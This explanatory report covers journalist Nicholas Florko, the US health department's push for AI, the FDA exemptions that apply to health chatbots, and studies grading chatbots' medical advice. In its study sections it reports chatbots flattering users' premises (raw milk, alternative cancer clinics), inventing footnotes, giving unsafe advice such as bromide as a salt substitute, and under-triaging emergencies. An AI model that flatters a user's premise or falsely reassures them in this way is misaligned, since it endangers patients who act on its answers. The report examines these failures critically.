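# Nicholas Florko's reporting on chatbots and medical advice

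## Nicholas Florko and his published work on chatbots and health

Nicholas Florko is an American journalist who works for STAT, a health and science news outlet. Before that, he spent two years as a staff writer at *The Atlantic*. Most of his reporting covers the politics and business of health, from drug pricing to lobbying by candy makers.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok let people converse with a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Many people now ask them about symptoms, diets and drugs. There is no confirmed article by Florko about those people, but he may have written one, since the public notices about his career mention only a handful of stories from more than eight years of work. The closest candidate is "Drink Whole Milk, Eat Red Meat, and Use ChatGPT", which *The Atlantic* published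 in February 2026, while he was on its staff. It is about the US health department's promotion of AI, not about patients. It is written as "we", which suggests at least two reporters, but the copies of its opening that circulate online carry no byline, so Florko's part in it is unconfirmed.

Other writers produced *The Atlantic*'s best-known pieces on the subject that year. Sage Lazzaro wrote the April article on people whose health anxiety grew as they questioned ChatGPT. A forum user, highplainsdem (2026), excerpted it under its original title, *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral*. A pathologist wrote a June article on AI in hospitals.

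### Career

Florko studied international studies and biology at American University in Washington. He then worked for Inside Health Policy, a trade publisher, where he became managing editor of *FDA Week*, which covers the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA approves drugs and decides which medical software needs review before sale. According to Roush (2018), in *STAT hires Florko as DC correspondent*, he usually covered litigation, drug pricing, generic drugs, pharmaceutical compounding and off-label promotion (marketing a drug for uses the FDA has not approved) there.

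Florko started at STAT on September 10, 2018, as its Washington correspondent. A Milken Institute biography from those years, *Nicholas Florko*, lists him as the writer of D.C. Diagnosis, STAT's weekly newsletter on Washington. He later became STAT's first reporter on the "commercial determinants of health", a public health term for how companies' financial interests affect people's health.

His most prominent work from that period is a three-part investigation into hepatitis C in prisons. Florko reported on prisons' refusal to provide effective treatments for the disease, which killed hundreds of incarcerated people. The series made him a 2023 finalist for a Livingston Award, an American prize for young journalists. He also bought raw (unpasteurized) milk on the black market, according to Roush's *Florko departs STAT News for The Atlantic* (2024).

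*The Atlantic* hired Florko in September 2024, and he wrote there about the candy industry's lobbying in Washington and the lasting appeal of smoking. He also covered Colorado governor Jared Polis's role in Make America Healthy Again, the movement around Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Kennedy leads the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA.

STAT announced on August 17, 2026 that it was hiring Florko back. Roush (2026), in *STAT hires two new reporters*, described the job as a new beat on declining trust in science, meant to help readers understand where and why that trust is breaking down and what the consequences are.

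*Ideological fluoride* (2026), Nancy Scola's profile of Florko in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how he reports. Scola met Florko, who is thirty-five, at the September conference of Children's Health Defense, an organization that Kennedy founded and that many journalists describe as anti-vaccine. Most of the reporters in the room had come for Kennedy's main speech. Florko walked the halls introducing himself to attendees to learn why they distrust medical guidance. "I think vaccines save lives," he told Scola, but he added that he could understand a parent who hears conflicting information and chooses differently than he would.

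Florko defends the beat by arguing that journalists have long avoided people who say a vaccine harmed them or a relative, partly for fear of spreading misleading claims. Those people, he says, conclude that the press has no interest in them, and many come to believe that the pharmaceutical industry controls what it prints. They then discount everything else that mainstream outlets publish about health. Florko acknowledges the concern about giving false claims an audience, but he said the press has avoided these people for a decade and belief in the claims has only grown. "We probably have to try something else," he said.

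The growth he points to does not settle the matter, because belief might have grown even faster with more coverage. STAT's answer to the risk is that it can listen and still challenge false statements. Gideon Gil, one of its managing editors, told Scola that the outlet would not become "a mouthpiece for misinformation".

### Why people ask, and how many do

Disappointment with doctors also helps explain why people take medical questions to chatbots. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*, which carries interviews by *The New York Times*, describes a fairly ordinary case. A patient named Goldberg messaged her doctor, who advised her to stop smoking, avoid alcohol and exercise regularly, though she doesn't smoke or drink and works out three times a week. The doctor also told her to eat "adequate protein" for her bones but didn't say how much. Goldberg asked ChatGPT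 the same question and got a daily target in grams within seconds. She then wrote to the doctor that she could get more information from ChatGPT.

Goldberg said that she didn't really trust ChatGPT, but she had become disillusioned with "corporate medical care", and the chatbot answered her question. The number of grams it gave was precise but may still have been wrong for her. Even so, her story makes it hard to attribute the use of chatbots to credulity alone, because people can doubt a source and still use it when the alternative is a form letter.

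In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy research organization, 32% of US adults, or roughly 85 million people, said they had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. The figure depends on what people remember and what they consider a chatbot.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) repeated the figure in March. OpenAI produced the count itself and decides which conversations are about health, and outsiders cannot inspect them. The company also has a commercial reason to show that demand is high, at a time when technology companies are releasing products built specifically for health questions.

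The two numbers shouldn't be compared directly, because KFF counted Americans who had asked any chatbot about health at least once in a year, while OpenAI counted users of a single product worldwide on a single day. Neither figure shows how much depends on the answers, since someone who wants a protein target counts the same as someone with chest pain who is deciding whether to call an ambulance.

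### What a chatbot does with a health question

When a person types a question, the program joins it to the earlier part of the conversation and to standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. It then cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The large language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until the answer is complete. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

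P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Each token depends on the question and on everything the model has already produced.

These probabilities come from training. Developers first run the model over a very large body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. That text may include medical textbooks, forum posts and advertisements for supplements. Later, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust it again to produce more of the kind of answer that gets high ratings. Many chatbots can also search the web before they reply, and the pages they find become part of the text that the model continues.

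Suppose someone writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to take. Ibuprofen is a likely word in the answer. If the person adds that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, ibuprofen should become much less likely, because medical writing about warfarin often warns of bleeding with that kind of painkiller. Without that detail, nothing in the text lowers the probability. A doctor or pharmacist might find the prescription in the patient's record, but a chatbot has the record only if the user supplies it. It also cannot physically check for a stiff neck. It can ask about other drugs and symptoms, but nothing in the way it generates text forces it to do so before it answers.

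A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot makes up and presents as fact. The procedure above can produce such statements because it selects for likely text, and a false sentence can be likely. For example, references follow a rigid pattern of author, title, journal and year, so a model can fill in the pattern convincingly when no such article exists. Web search helps, though a model can still misreport a page it has found.

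An article from The Conversation, excerpted in beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), describes a scene in which a person just diagnosed with early-stage cancer asks a chatbot which alternative clinics can successfully treat it. The reply is polished and has footnotes, but some of its claims have no basis and the footnotes lead nowhere. The scene is a composite that represents, "roughly speaking", what seven researchers found when they tested five popular chatbots on health information. The error is hard to catch because readers commonly take footnotes as a sign that somebody has checked the claims, and here the footnotes are false too.

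The chatbot also fails to question the user's premise that some alternative clinic can cure cancer. This is an example of what researchers call sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. One likely cause is the stage of training in which people rate answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so when developers adjust a model towards well-liked answers, it can learn to agree with users as well as to be polite and clear.

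Nicholas Tiller, a research associate at the Lundquist Institute for Biomedical Innovation in California, found something similar when testing chatbots. Tiller told Newsday (2026) that some of the worst answers came in reply to leading questions, such as those that presume drinking raw milk is good. The question "Is raw milk safe?" invites an answer about bacteria, but a chatbot can answer "How much raw milk should I drink for my digestion?" with an amount and never mention bacteria.

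A sycophantic answer may contain no hallucinations and still be harmful because it omits a warning. Such an omission is harder to detect by checking facts one at a time.

Tiller's observation fits sycophancy but doesn't prove that sycophancy was the cause. People who already believe in raw milk probably write much of the text that assumes its benefits, and a model that continues such text will tend to reproduce their claims, whether or not it is sycophantic. A cleaner test would ask a chatbot the same medical question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's belief stated, and compare the answers. Under either explanation, the wording of the question can change the advice the user gets.

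## The February 2026 Atlantic article on the US health department and chatbots

Kennedy wants chatbots to play a much larger part in American medicine. The Atlantic's *Drink Whole Milk, Eat Red Meat, and Use ChatGPT* opens with a speech he gave in Nashville in early February 2026, on his "Take Back Your Health" tour. He spoke about protein, ultra-processed food and AI, and promised an army of bots that would transform medicine, eliminate fraud and give everyone a virtual doctor in their pocket. The article then covers what HHS was doing with AI at the time.

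Florko had been covering Kennedy's movement for the magazine. In *The States Are Going Full RFK Jr*, Florko (2025) argued that the movement's biggest wins were not coming from Washington. Because his part in the February article is unconfirmed, this report attributes its findings to the magazine rather than to him.

### What HHS was doing with AI

"The AI revolution has arrived," Kennedy told Congress in May 2025. The next month, the FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot to speed up drug reviews and help staff with other work. According to NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*, security concerns kept Elsa off the internet, which limited what it could do. For example, a reviewer couldn't use it to look up a trial published the month before. Even so, NOTUS found that critics of the rollout were optimistic.

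HHS gave ChatGPT to all its employees in September 2025. Deputy secretary Jim O'Neill announced it in an email with the subject line "AI Deployment", according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. The email told staff to be "vigilant against barriers that could slow our progress", a phrase that could cover privacy reviews.

In December the department published an "AI Strategy" to modernize its work, help scientists and advance Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again campaign. Swenson (2025), in *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. turns to AI to make America healthy again*, reported that HHS called the plan a "first step" and wanted a "try-first" culture among its staff. The plan raised questions about how the department would protect people's health information.

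The Atlantic's reporters then saw a more recent email encouraging everyone at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the HHS agency that tracks and fights disease, to start experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. By March 3, HHS had begun to phase out Claude, according to Aguilar (2026) in *HHS starts phasing out Claude*, published in STAT's health technology newsletter.

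In late January 2026 HHS published an inventory of roughly 400 ways in which it uses AI. Many involve office chores. Staff use or plan to use chatbots to write social media posts, redact public records and draft "justifications for personnel actions". One entry is "AI in Slack", a reference to the workplace messaging program. Others involve managing electronic health records, reviewing grants, summarizing scientific papers and finding patterns in messy data.

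Swenson reported that HHS had 271 active or planned uses of AI in 2024 and expected 70% more the following year, which would make about 460. An inventory of 400 is an increase of nearly half, so growth was fast but slower than the department had projected, assuming that both counts used the same definitions. The total is a poor measure of importance, since a messaging feature counts as much as a tool that helps to review drugs. Other coverage criticized a lack of transparency, as the title of KFF Health News' *HHS Aggressively Rolling Out AI, Data Show, But Transparency Is Missing* (2026) shows.

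The Atlantic's factual claims have good support. Kennedy spoke in public, HHS published the inventory, and a CDC employee showed the reporters the email. The magazine also interviewed several HHS officials and withheld their names because they feared for their jobs. Readers can't judge how well placed those officials are, so the officials' opinions carry less weight than the documents.

Someone could fairly disagree with the magazine's judgment that the uses "do not seem to amount to an 'AI revolution'", since summarizing research faster may matter a great deal to an agency that reads thousands of studies. But the list looks very different from the speech in Nashville, because automating paperwork need not bring a department any closer to a virtual doctor.

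### RealFood.gov and Grok

One of the department's chatbots was for the public. The government released new dietary guidelines on January 7, 2026, and launched a website, RealFood.gov, to go with them. The site presents Kennedy's vision of the American diet, including a new food pyramid, and offers "real answers about real food" from AI. When a visitor types a question and clicks a button, a new window opens and the question is answered by Grok, a general-purpose commercial chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

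Kyle Diamantas, who heads the FDA's Human Foods Program, drew public attention to the tool in February. STAT then reported that the chatbot's answers cast doubt on the website's own content, according to a summary in KFF Health News' *FDA Considers Banning BHA, An Additive In Many Processed Foods*. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* quotes one such answer. Asked whether high-quality research supports the pyramid, Grok replied that many nutrition scientists had raised concerns about the evidence and the process behind the final version, but it found support for the advice to limit added sugar and ultra-processed food.

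A writer whose article appears on the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's website asked Grok which protein sources are healthiest. Grok listed plant proteins, fish and seafood, lean poultry and eggs, and advised limiting red and processed meat. The American Heart Association gives similar advice. The week before, Kennedy had told the country's largest cattle trade show that "beef is back on the menu".

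On these questions, Grok gave more conventional advice than the government site that sent people to it. It did worse when a request assumed the pyramid was sound. Grok produced a daily meal plan to fit the new guidelines, and only a later response included the warning that the plan had too much saturated fat and protein and too little fiber. A person who acted on the first answer would have missed that correction. Tiller saw something similar with leading questions about raw milk.

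Grok also recommended foods for people to insert into their rectums, as IBTimes UK reported in its headline. This suggests that HHS had not restricted the tool to nutrition.

A visitor to a government health site might reasonably assume that health officials have checked the tool it recommends. Suppose the visitor has chronic kidney disease, for which doctors often recommend less protein. The site urges Americans to eat protein at every meal, so the visitor follows its link to Grok and asks for a high-protein menu without mentioning the disease. Unless Grok asks about illnesses or adds a warning, the visitor gets a menu that could do harm.

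### Which chatbots the FDA reviews

Grok can answer that visitor without FDA review. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, and two exemptions cover most health chatbots. The pathologist's June 2026 article in The Atlantic, *Doctors Are Worried About AI. They Use It Anyway*, explains both exemptions.

The first covers software for doctors. A "clinical decision support tool" usually avoids FDA oversight if it relies on existing medical literature, doesn't analyze scans or other images, explains its reasoning, and leaves diagnosis and treatment to a physician. The pathologist has lost count of the generative AI products the hospital has offered its staff. None of them has FDA approval for medical use. Most of the ones doctors use seem to meet the four conditions.

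The other exemption is for consumer wellness products, which can skip review if their makers present them as aids to "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" rather than as a way to identify or treat a particular disease. That wording comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, years before ChatGPT existed or Kennedy ran HHS.

Because the rule depends on a product's purpose, what a company says about the product matters a great deal. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI warn users that their health chatbots are not meant to provide medical care or recommend treatment. An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that Claude is for "helping people prepare for conversations with their doctors, not replacing them".

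The pathologist doubts that the products stay within those limits. Musk encourages people to use Grok for second medical opinions and to interpret their X-rays and MRI scans. In a marketing video for ChatGPT Health, the app reassures people that their lab results are in a healthy range and encourages them to keep taking cholesterol medication. Hims & Hers, a medical start-up, sells Labs AI, which interprets the results of up to 130 biomarker tests and offers a "personalized, and actionable analysis". The pathologist, who also reads lab results and gives patients personal advice, asks how the products' work is different.

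Patrick Carroll, chief medical officer of Hims & Hers, told The Atlantic that diagnosis and treatment belong to clinicians and that Labs AI reinforces that boundary. Dominic King of Microsoft AI said that its Copilot app supports conversations with clinicians and doesn't give "a single, firm diagnosis". OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and xAI did not respond.

King's answer fairly describes some uses. A person who wants to understand the word "biopsy" before an appointment doesn't need an FDA-approved product. The answer fits the cholesterol example less well, because a patient who is told that the results look fine and to keep taking the pills may see no reason to call a doctor.

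Most of these apps also invite users to connect their medical records and wearable devices. The pathologist takes this as a sign that the companies are offering more than general information, which wouldn't require anyone's records. But a chatbot with access to a user's warfarin prescription is more likely to warn against ibuprofen. Connecting records makes the answers safer but also makes them look more like medical care, which is a problem for a rule that tries to separate wellness from medicine.

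HHS is also in an awkward position because it promotes chatbots to its staff and the public while one of its agencies, the FDA, decides which of them need review. Diamantas runs the FDA's food program, not its device reviews, and there is no evidence that Kennedy or anyone else pressed the FDA not to review Grok. The exemption would probably cover Grok anyway. Still, an FDA official who wanted to treat Grok or ChatGPT as a medical device would be restricting a product that HHS recommends or uses.

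Some developers are seeking approval regardless. Aguilar reported in March that a start-up called RecovryAI had received an FDA breakthrough designation for a chatbot that helps patients recover from joint replacement surgery. The designation gives a company faster and closer contact with reviewers but doesn't allow it to sell the product. At that point the FDA had not authorized any device that relies on a large language model. The technology doesn't fit the agency's usual methods of validation, partly because users can phrase a question in endless ways and get different answers, whereas a reviewer can test a heart monitor against known heart rhythms.

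Haider Warraich, a cardiologist at the government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, is funding a chatbot for heart conditions and plans to take it through full FDA authorization. Warraich hopes it will eventually evaluate and treat patients safely without a doctor. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who studies AI diagnosis, praised the approach but warned that it will take years and that many other products will reach the market with little scrutiny in the meantime.

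Another proposal would treat medical chatbots more like doctors. A chatbot would pass a licensing exam and then work under supervision, as new physicians do in a residency, instead of seeking approval for every function. The supervised period would probably be more useful than the exam. Rodman helped lead a study in which ChatGPT beat hundreds of physicians at diagnosis from written cases and patient information, but said that even this result did not prove ChatGPT was ready for routine practice.

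### The case for a virtual doctor

The administration argues for AI in medicine by pointing to widespread chronic disease and the lack of doctors in rural areas, according to The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026). At a clinical AI event held by HHS (2026), Thomas Keane, a physician who leads the department's health technology office, said the goal was to improve the access, affordability and impact of healthcare. Keane gave the example of strokes, which doctors can now correct in ways that were impossible when Keane was training, and credited technology, including AI, for much of the change.

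That is a real advance, but stroke teams work in hospitals, where specialists examine the patient and are responsible for the result. The advance provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can safely advise someone alone at home.

The argument from access is stronger. If the nearest doctor is three hours away, the fair comparison may be between a chatbot and no advice, and a chatbot could help even if it is worse than a doctor. How much it helps depends on the problem. It can explain a prescription or suggest questions for a rare appointment, but it can't draw blood or feel an abdomen, and a patient who needs a scan still has to travel for one.

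Utah is testing a narrower version of the idea in a pilot program, backed by Trump officials, in which AI chatbots refill prescriptions instantly. When the Post described the program in June, about three months after it began, humans oversaw the decisions, but there were plans to make it fully autonomous. At the time, neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practice medicine. Refilling a prescription is much easier than writing the first one, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. Success in Utah would therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot can diagnose new illnesses.

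Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, supports such trials because they produce data on which tasks AI can safely take over. He worries more about entrepreneurs who overstate what the technology can do. Some have large ambitions. Martin Varsavsky and Armando Cuesta were already building a medical chatbot, Certuma, when they began writing a book with the working title *The Last Doctor*. Wachter expects that people will at some point trust AI more than it deserves. "People will get hurt and probably people will be killed", he said in the Post's report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also carried.

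The pathologist compares the situation to the rise of Uber and Lyft, which avoided or ignored taxi regulations until they had so many customers that governments changed the law to suit them. Medical chatbots may be following the same course. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 80% of doctors said they already used AI tools at work. The comparison is imperfect because patients may not find out for months that the advice was wrong, unlike passengers, who can usually tell whether a ride went well.

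## How well chatbots advise patients

Kennedy's virtual doctor would have to find out from the patient what is wrong, reach a diagnosis and give advice that the patient can follow. Researchers have tested chatbots on all three tasks, independently of Florko's reporting. The results vary greatly, depending mainly on who describes the illness.

### Diagnosis with the facts on file

Microsoft published some of the most favorable results in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that ask questions, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians with textbooks and online references did so in 36%. On more typical cases from emergency departments,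 the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a procedure in which neither the AI nor the doctor sees the whole case at the start. Each has to choose what to ask, which tests to order, and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals facts on request. This procedure is closer to real practice than an exam question, which usually contains every fact the candidate needs.

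The size of the system's lead over doctors depends on how the doctors had to work. The earlier version of the study found the system four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the published version, the ratio is nearly the same for doctors without references, who scored 22%, but only a little over two for doctors with references. The doctors were also generalists working alone on cases that normally go to specialists or teams. The lead is smaller but still large on the emergency cases, which are closer to what most patients have.

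Patients at home don't have Microsoft's panel of AI agents, but most of its ability came from the underlying models, which also run ordinary chatbots. Сизов (2026) reported in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short, simple prompt. Microsoft's system added about four points. It helped the newer GPT-5.5 more on those cases, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, scored only 46.4% on its own, so a patient's choice of chatbot may matter a good deal.

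Unlike most patients, however, the Gatekeeper has the complete record and can supply test results within moments. A person at home may not think a stiff neck is worth mentioning and can't provide a brain scan.

### Adding the patient

To measure how much difference the patient makes, researchers at the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 adults, selected to represent the UK population, and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever source they preferred,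 which for most people was a search engine.

The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models in the trial, GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3, which identified 95% of the conditions. People who used the same models identified 34%, according to Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Participants who used search engines did slightly better, at more than 40%, a difference that Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes as statistically meaningful. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

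Working alone and given all the facts, the models named nearly every condition but recommended the right action only 56% of the time. When people used the models, that figure fell to 44%. The right action matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. For example, someone with chest pain can call an ambulance without knowing the cause.

Participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, and many supplied it a little at a time. The chatbot's replies mixed good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell which was which. Some ignored correct diagnoses.

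Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek medical attention immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could kill a real patient.

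Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the trial, told Science News that the reason for this change isn't known. One plausible explanation is that medical writing strongly links a sudden, "worst ever" headache with this kind of bleeding. Those words would make a warning more probable, just as the word "warfarin" should make ibuprofen less probable. The second participant didn't say how quickly the pain began, perhaps without realizing that it mattered. A doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would normally ask about this.

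Mahdi says the problem was the "interaction with people", which could sound like blaming the users. Lin, a family doctor, argues that the chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients may not know is relevant. Lin's argument is persuasive, because patients can't be expected to know which symptom separates a migraine from a hemorrhage when that uncertainty is largely why they are asking.

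The participants were acting out scenarios, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone with a real hemorrhage knows that the pain came on suddenly and doesn't have to pick that detail out of a written description. But a real patient may be frightened or confused, and has no doctor's summary to copy from. The trial also had no group that described the scenarios to a doctor, so it cannot show how much information would have been lost in an ordinary appointment.

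The three models date from 2024, and GPT-5.5's scores show that newer ones can be very good at diagnosis. Better diagnosis alone might not have helped the Oxford participants, since the older models could already get 95% of the answers right. A chatbot that asks better questions could help them a great deal.

Google has since tried its medical chatbot, AMIE, with real patients at a primary care clinic. Schaekermann (2026) announced the study for the company on October 8 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every chat. None of the conversations met the researchers' preset safety criteria for stopping, but the physicians corrected or supplemented up to six of them, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

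This is encouraging, but 98 chats are too few to rule out a dangerous error that happens occasionally. If 3% of all such chats needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 98 would be

0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and received its funding from Google's parent company. The patients also had a safeguard that people at home lack, because a physician could step in.

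### Errors in the answers

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested the answers people might get when they consult a chatbot unsupervised, as most do. They put 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", to each of four chatbots with no further instructions. Physicians then graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

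The physicians rated an answer as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would have written. They rated 21.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers as problematic, 27.5% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's (almost all from version 3.1). They also marked an answer as unsafe if following it could harm a patient. Claude had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 5%, while GPT-4o and Llama were both above 13%.

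Some of the unsafe advice was plainly wrong, such as GPT-4o's suggestion to gently shake a child's head to get playdough out of an ear. Other advice was dangerous only for certain people. Several answers recommended water for a sick or constipated child without finding out the child's age, and water can kill a young infant. Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods to lower blood pressure, but potassium can stop the heart of someone with kidney disease.

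The most common fault was a failure to ask about the patient. The chatbots nearly always answered immediately, and they tended to accept the user's own diagnosis. When asked how to treat sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o gave advice on sciatica without mentioning that the back pain could be early labor. Sycophancy is one possible cause, as with the questions about raw milk.

All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to only 80 of the 222 questions. But all four failed on only nine, including what to do about bleeding in pregnancy and how to treat hypothermia. A second chatbot would therefore often give a better answer, but the patient would still have to work out which one to believe.

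These percentages are rough because only one physician graded each answer, and another might have been stricter or more lenient. Draelos and colleagues also chose questions that ask for advice, because those carry the most risk, so the rates would probably be lower across all health questions. They reasonably argue that doctors' rate of unsafe answers is probably far below 5%, since doctors know their patients and can consult their records, but they did not test this by grading doctors.

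The paper estimates that even a 5% rate would mean more than two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. This assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people really send to chatbots, which no outsider can check. An unsafe answer also does no harm if the patient ignores it or if it omits a warning that would not have applied to them.

In early 2025, Nicholas Tiller's team ran a harsher test, asking five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each on subjects that attract misinformation, such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. About half of the 250 answers were problematic. Many of the questions were leading, such as those about raw milk, so the result probably overstates how often chatbots answer ordinary questions badly.

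Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced. Draelos and colleagues collected nearly all their answers between September and December 2024 and acknowledge that the share of unsafe answers has probably changed. Judging by GPT-5.5's performance on Microsoft's cases, newer models probably make fewer plain medical errors. That performance is weaker evidence that they have stopped answering too soon, because Microsoft's test required the system to gather facts, whereas a chatbot on a phone can answer the first message without gathering any.

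Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well a more recent product, ChatGPT Health, handles triage, or deciding how urgently a person needs care and where. OpenAI launched the product in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied each one in 16 ways to get 960 responses. Three physicians independently judged how urgent the cases were. ChatGPT Health did well with moderately urgent cases, Lin writes, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. In cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

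A tool that told everybody to see a doctor in the next day or two would make the same pattern of errors, getting moderately urgent cases right but mild cases and emergencies wrong. Delaying emergency care is a much more serious error than recommending a needless appointment, because it can be fatal rather than just waste time and money.

The study also found that ChatGPT Health was less likely to offer crisis help to suicidal patients who had identified a method of self-harm than to those who had not. Clinicians generally treat a specific method as a sign of greater danger.

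The test used clinicians' vignettes with no follow-up, whereas real users can reply, add a symptom or ask whether they should be worried. The Oxford trial gives little reason to expect that conversation would correct the errors, because the advice in that trial got worse when people took part. The 960 responses also come from only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of the 52%.

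Access to personal data may not solve the problem either. Google found that its AI agent for personal health tasks outperformed Gemini, its general chatbot. But 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps, according to *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026).

### What happens to people

All these studies grade answers or choices. None followed people who acted on a chatbot's advice at home to see whether they got better or worse, and the evidence on that is mostly individual stories.

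One of the best-documented cases is a poisoning that doctors in Seattle described in a medical journal in 2025. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride, one of the two components of table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide and took it for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and affects the brain. He arrived at the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and he soon began to see and hear things that weren't there.

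The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been correct for a question the man didn't mean to ask. As with the Oxford headache, the safety of the advice depended on the missing context.

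A chatbot can also do harm without giving any single piece of bad advice. Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence reposted the start of Lazzaro's article on health anxiety, which describes George Mallon, a 46-year-old in Liverpool whose preliminary blood results suggested that he might have cancer. He discussed it with ChatGPT for hours a day for nearly two weeks. "It just sent me around on this crazy Ferris wheel of emotion and fear," he said. Further tests showed that he did not have cancer, but he kept asking the chatbot about every sensation he felt.

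Physicians who graded ChatGPT's answers to Mallon one at a time might have found nothing wrong with them. The trouble came from the number of conversations he had, since a chatbot, unlike a doctor, is always available. It is hard to know how much of his anxiety ChatGPT caused, because he had a frightening test result and could have spent the same two weeks on a search engine.

Draelos and colleagues collected several other stories, mostly from news outlets and social media, about people whom chatbots helped. ChatGPT reportedly helped to identify a boy's tethered cord syndrome, a disorder in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it, as well as one woman's thyroid disease and cancer. It also reportedly saved the life of a man with rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys, by sending him to an emergency department. They also mention an elderly man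 whose care was delayed because ChatGPT falsely reassured him during a transient ischemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke.

These cases show that chatbots can both help and harm. They can't show how often either happens. The rate of harm among people who follow a chatbot's advice is

rate of harm = known cases ÷ (share of cases that become known × number of people who followed the advice).

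Only the first quantity on the right can be counted, even roughly. Suppose journalists and doctors have reported 20 serious injuries. The true total is 200 if one injury in ten becomes known, and 200,000 if one in 10,000 does. The share could well be small because, as Draelos and colleagues point out, hardly anyone searches the chat history of a patient who has just suffered a catastrophe. The patient may also never realize the advice was to blame.

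News coverage of good outcomes is skewed because a chatbot that catches a rare disease after doctors have missed it is more newsworthy than one that correctly tells somebody to rest a sprained ankle. The lawsuits that people brought in 2026 over chatbots' medical advice are no better as a sample, since they contain allegations that the companies can dispute, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

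Even a complete list of cases would not show what each person would have done without a chatbot. The man with rhabdomyolysis might have gone to the hospital a few hours later anyway, and the man with the transient ischemic attack might have stayed home even without ChatGPT's reassurance. Researchers could study this with a randomized trial that assigns people with real symptoms to use either a chatbot or their usual sources of advice, then follows their health for several months.

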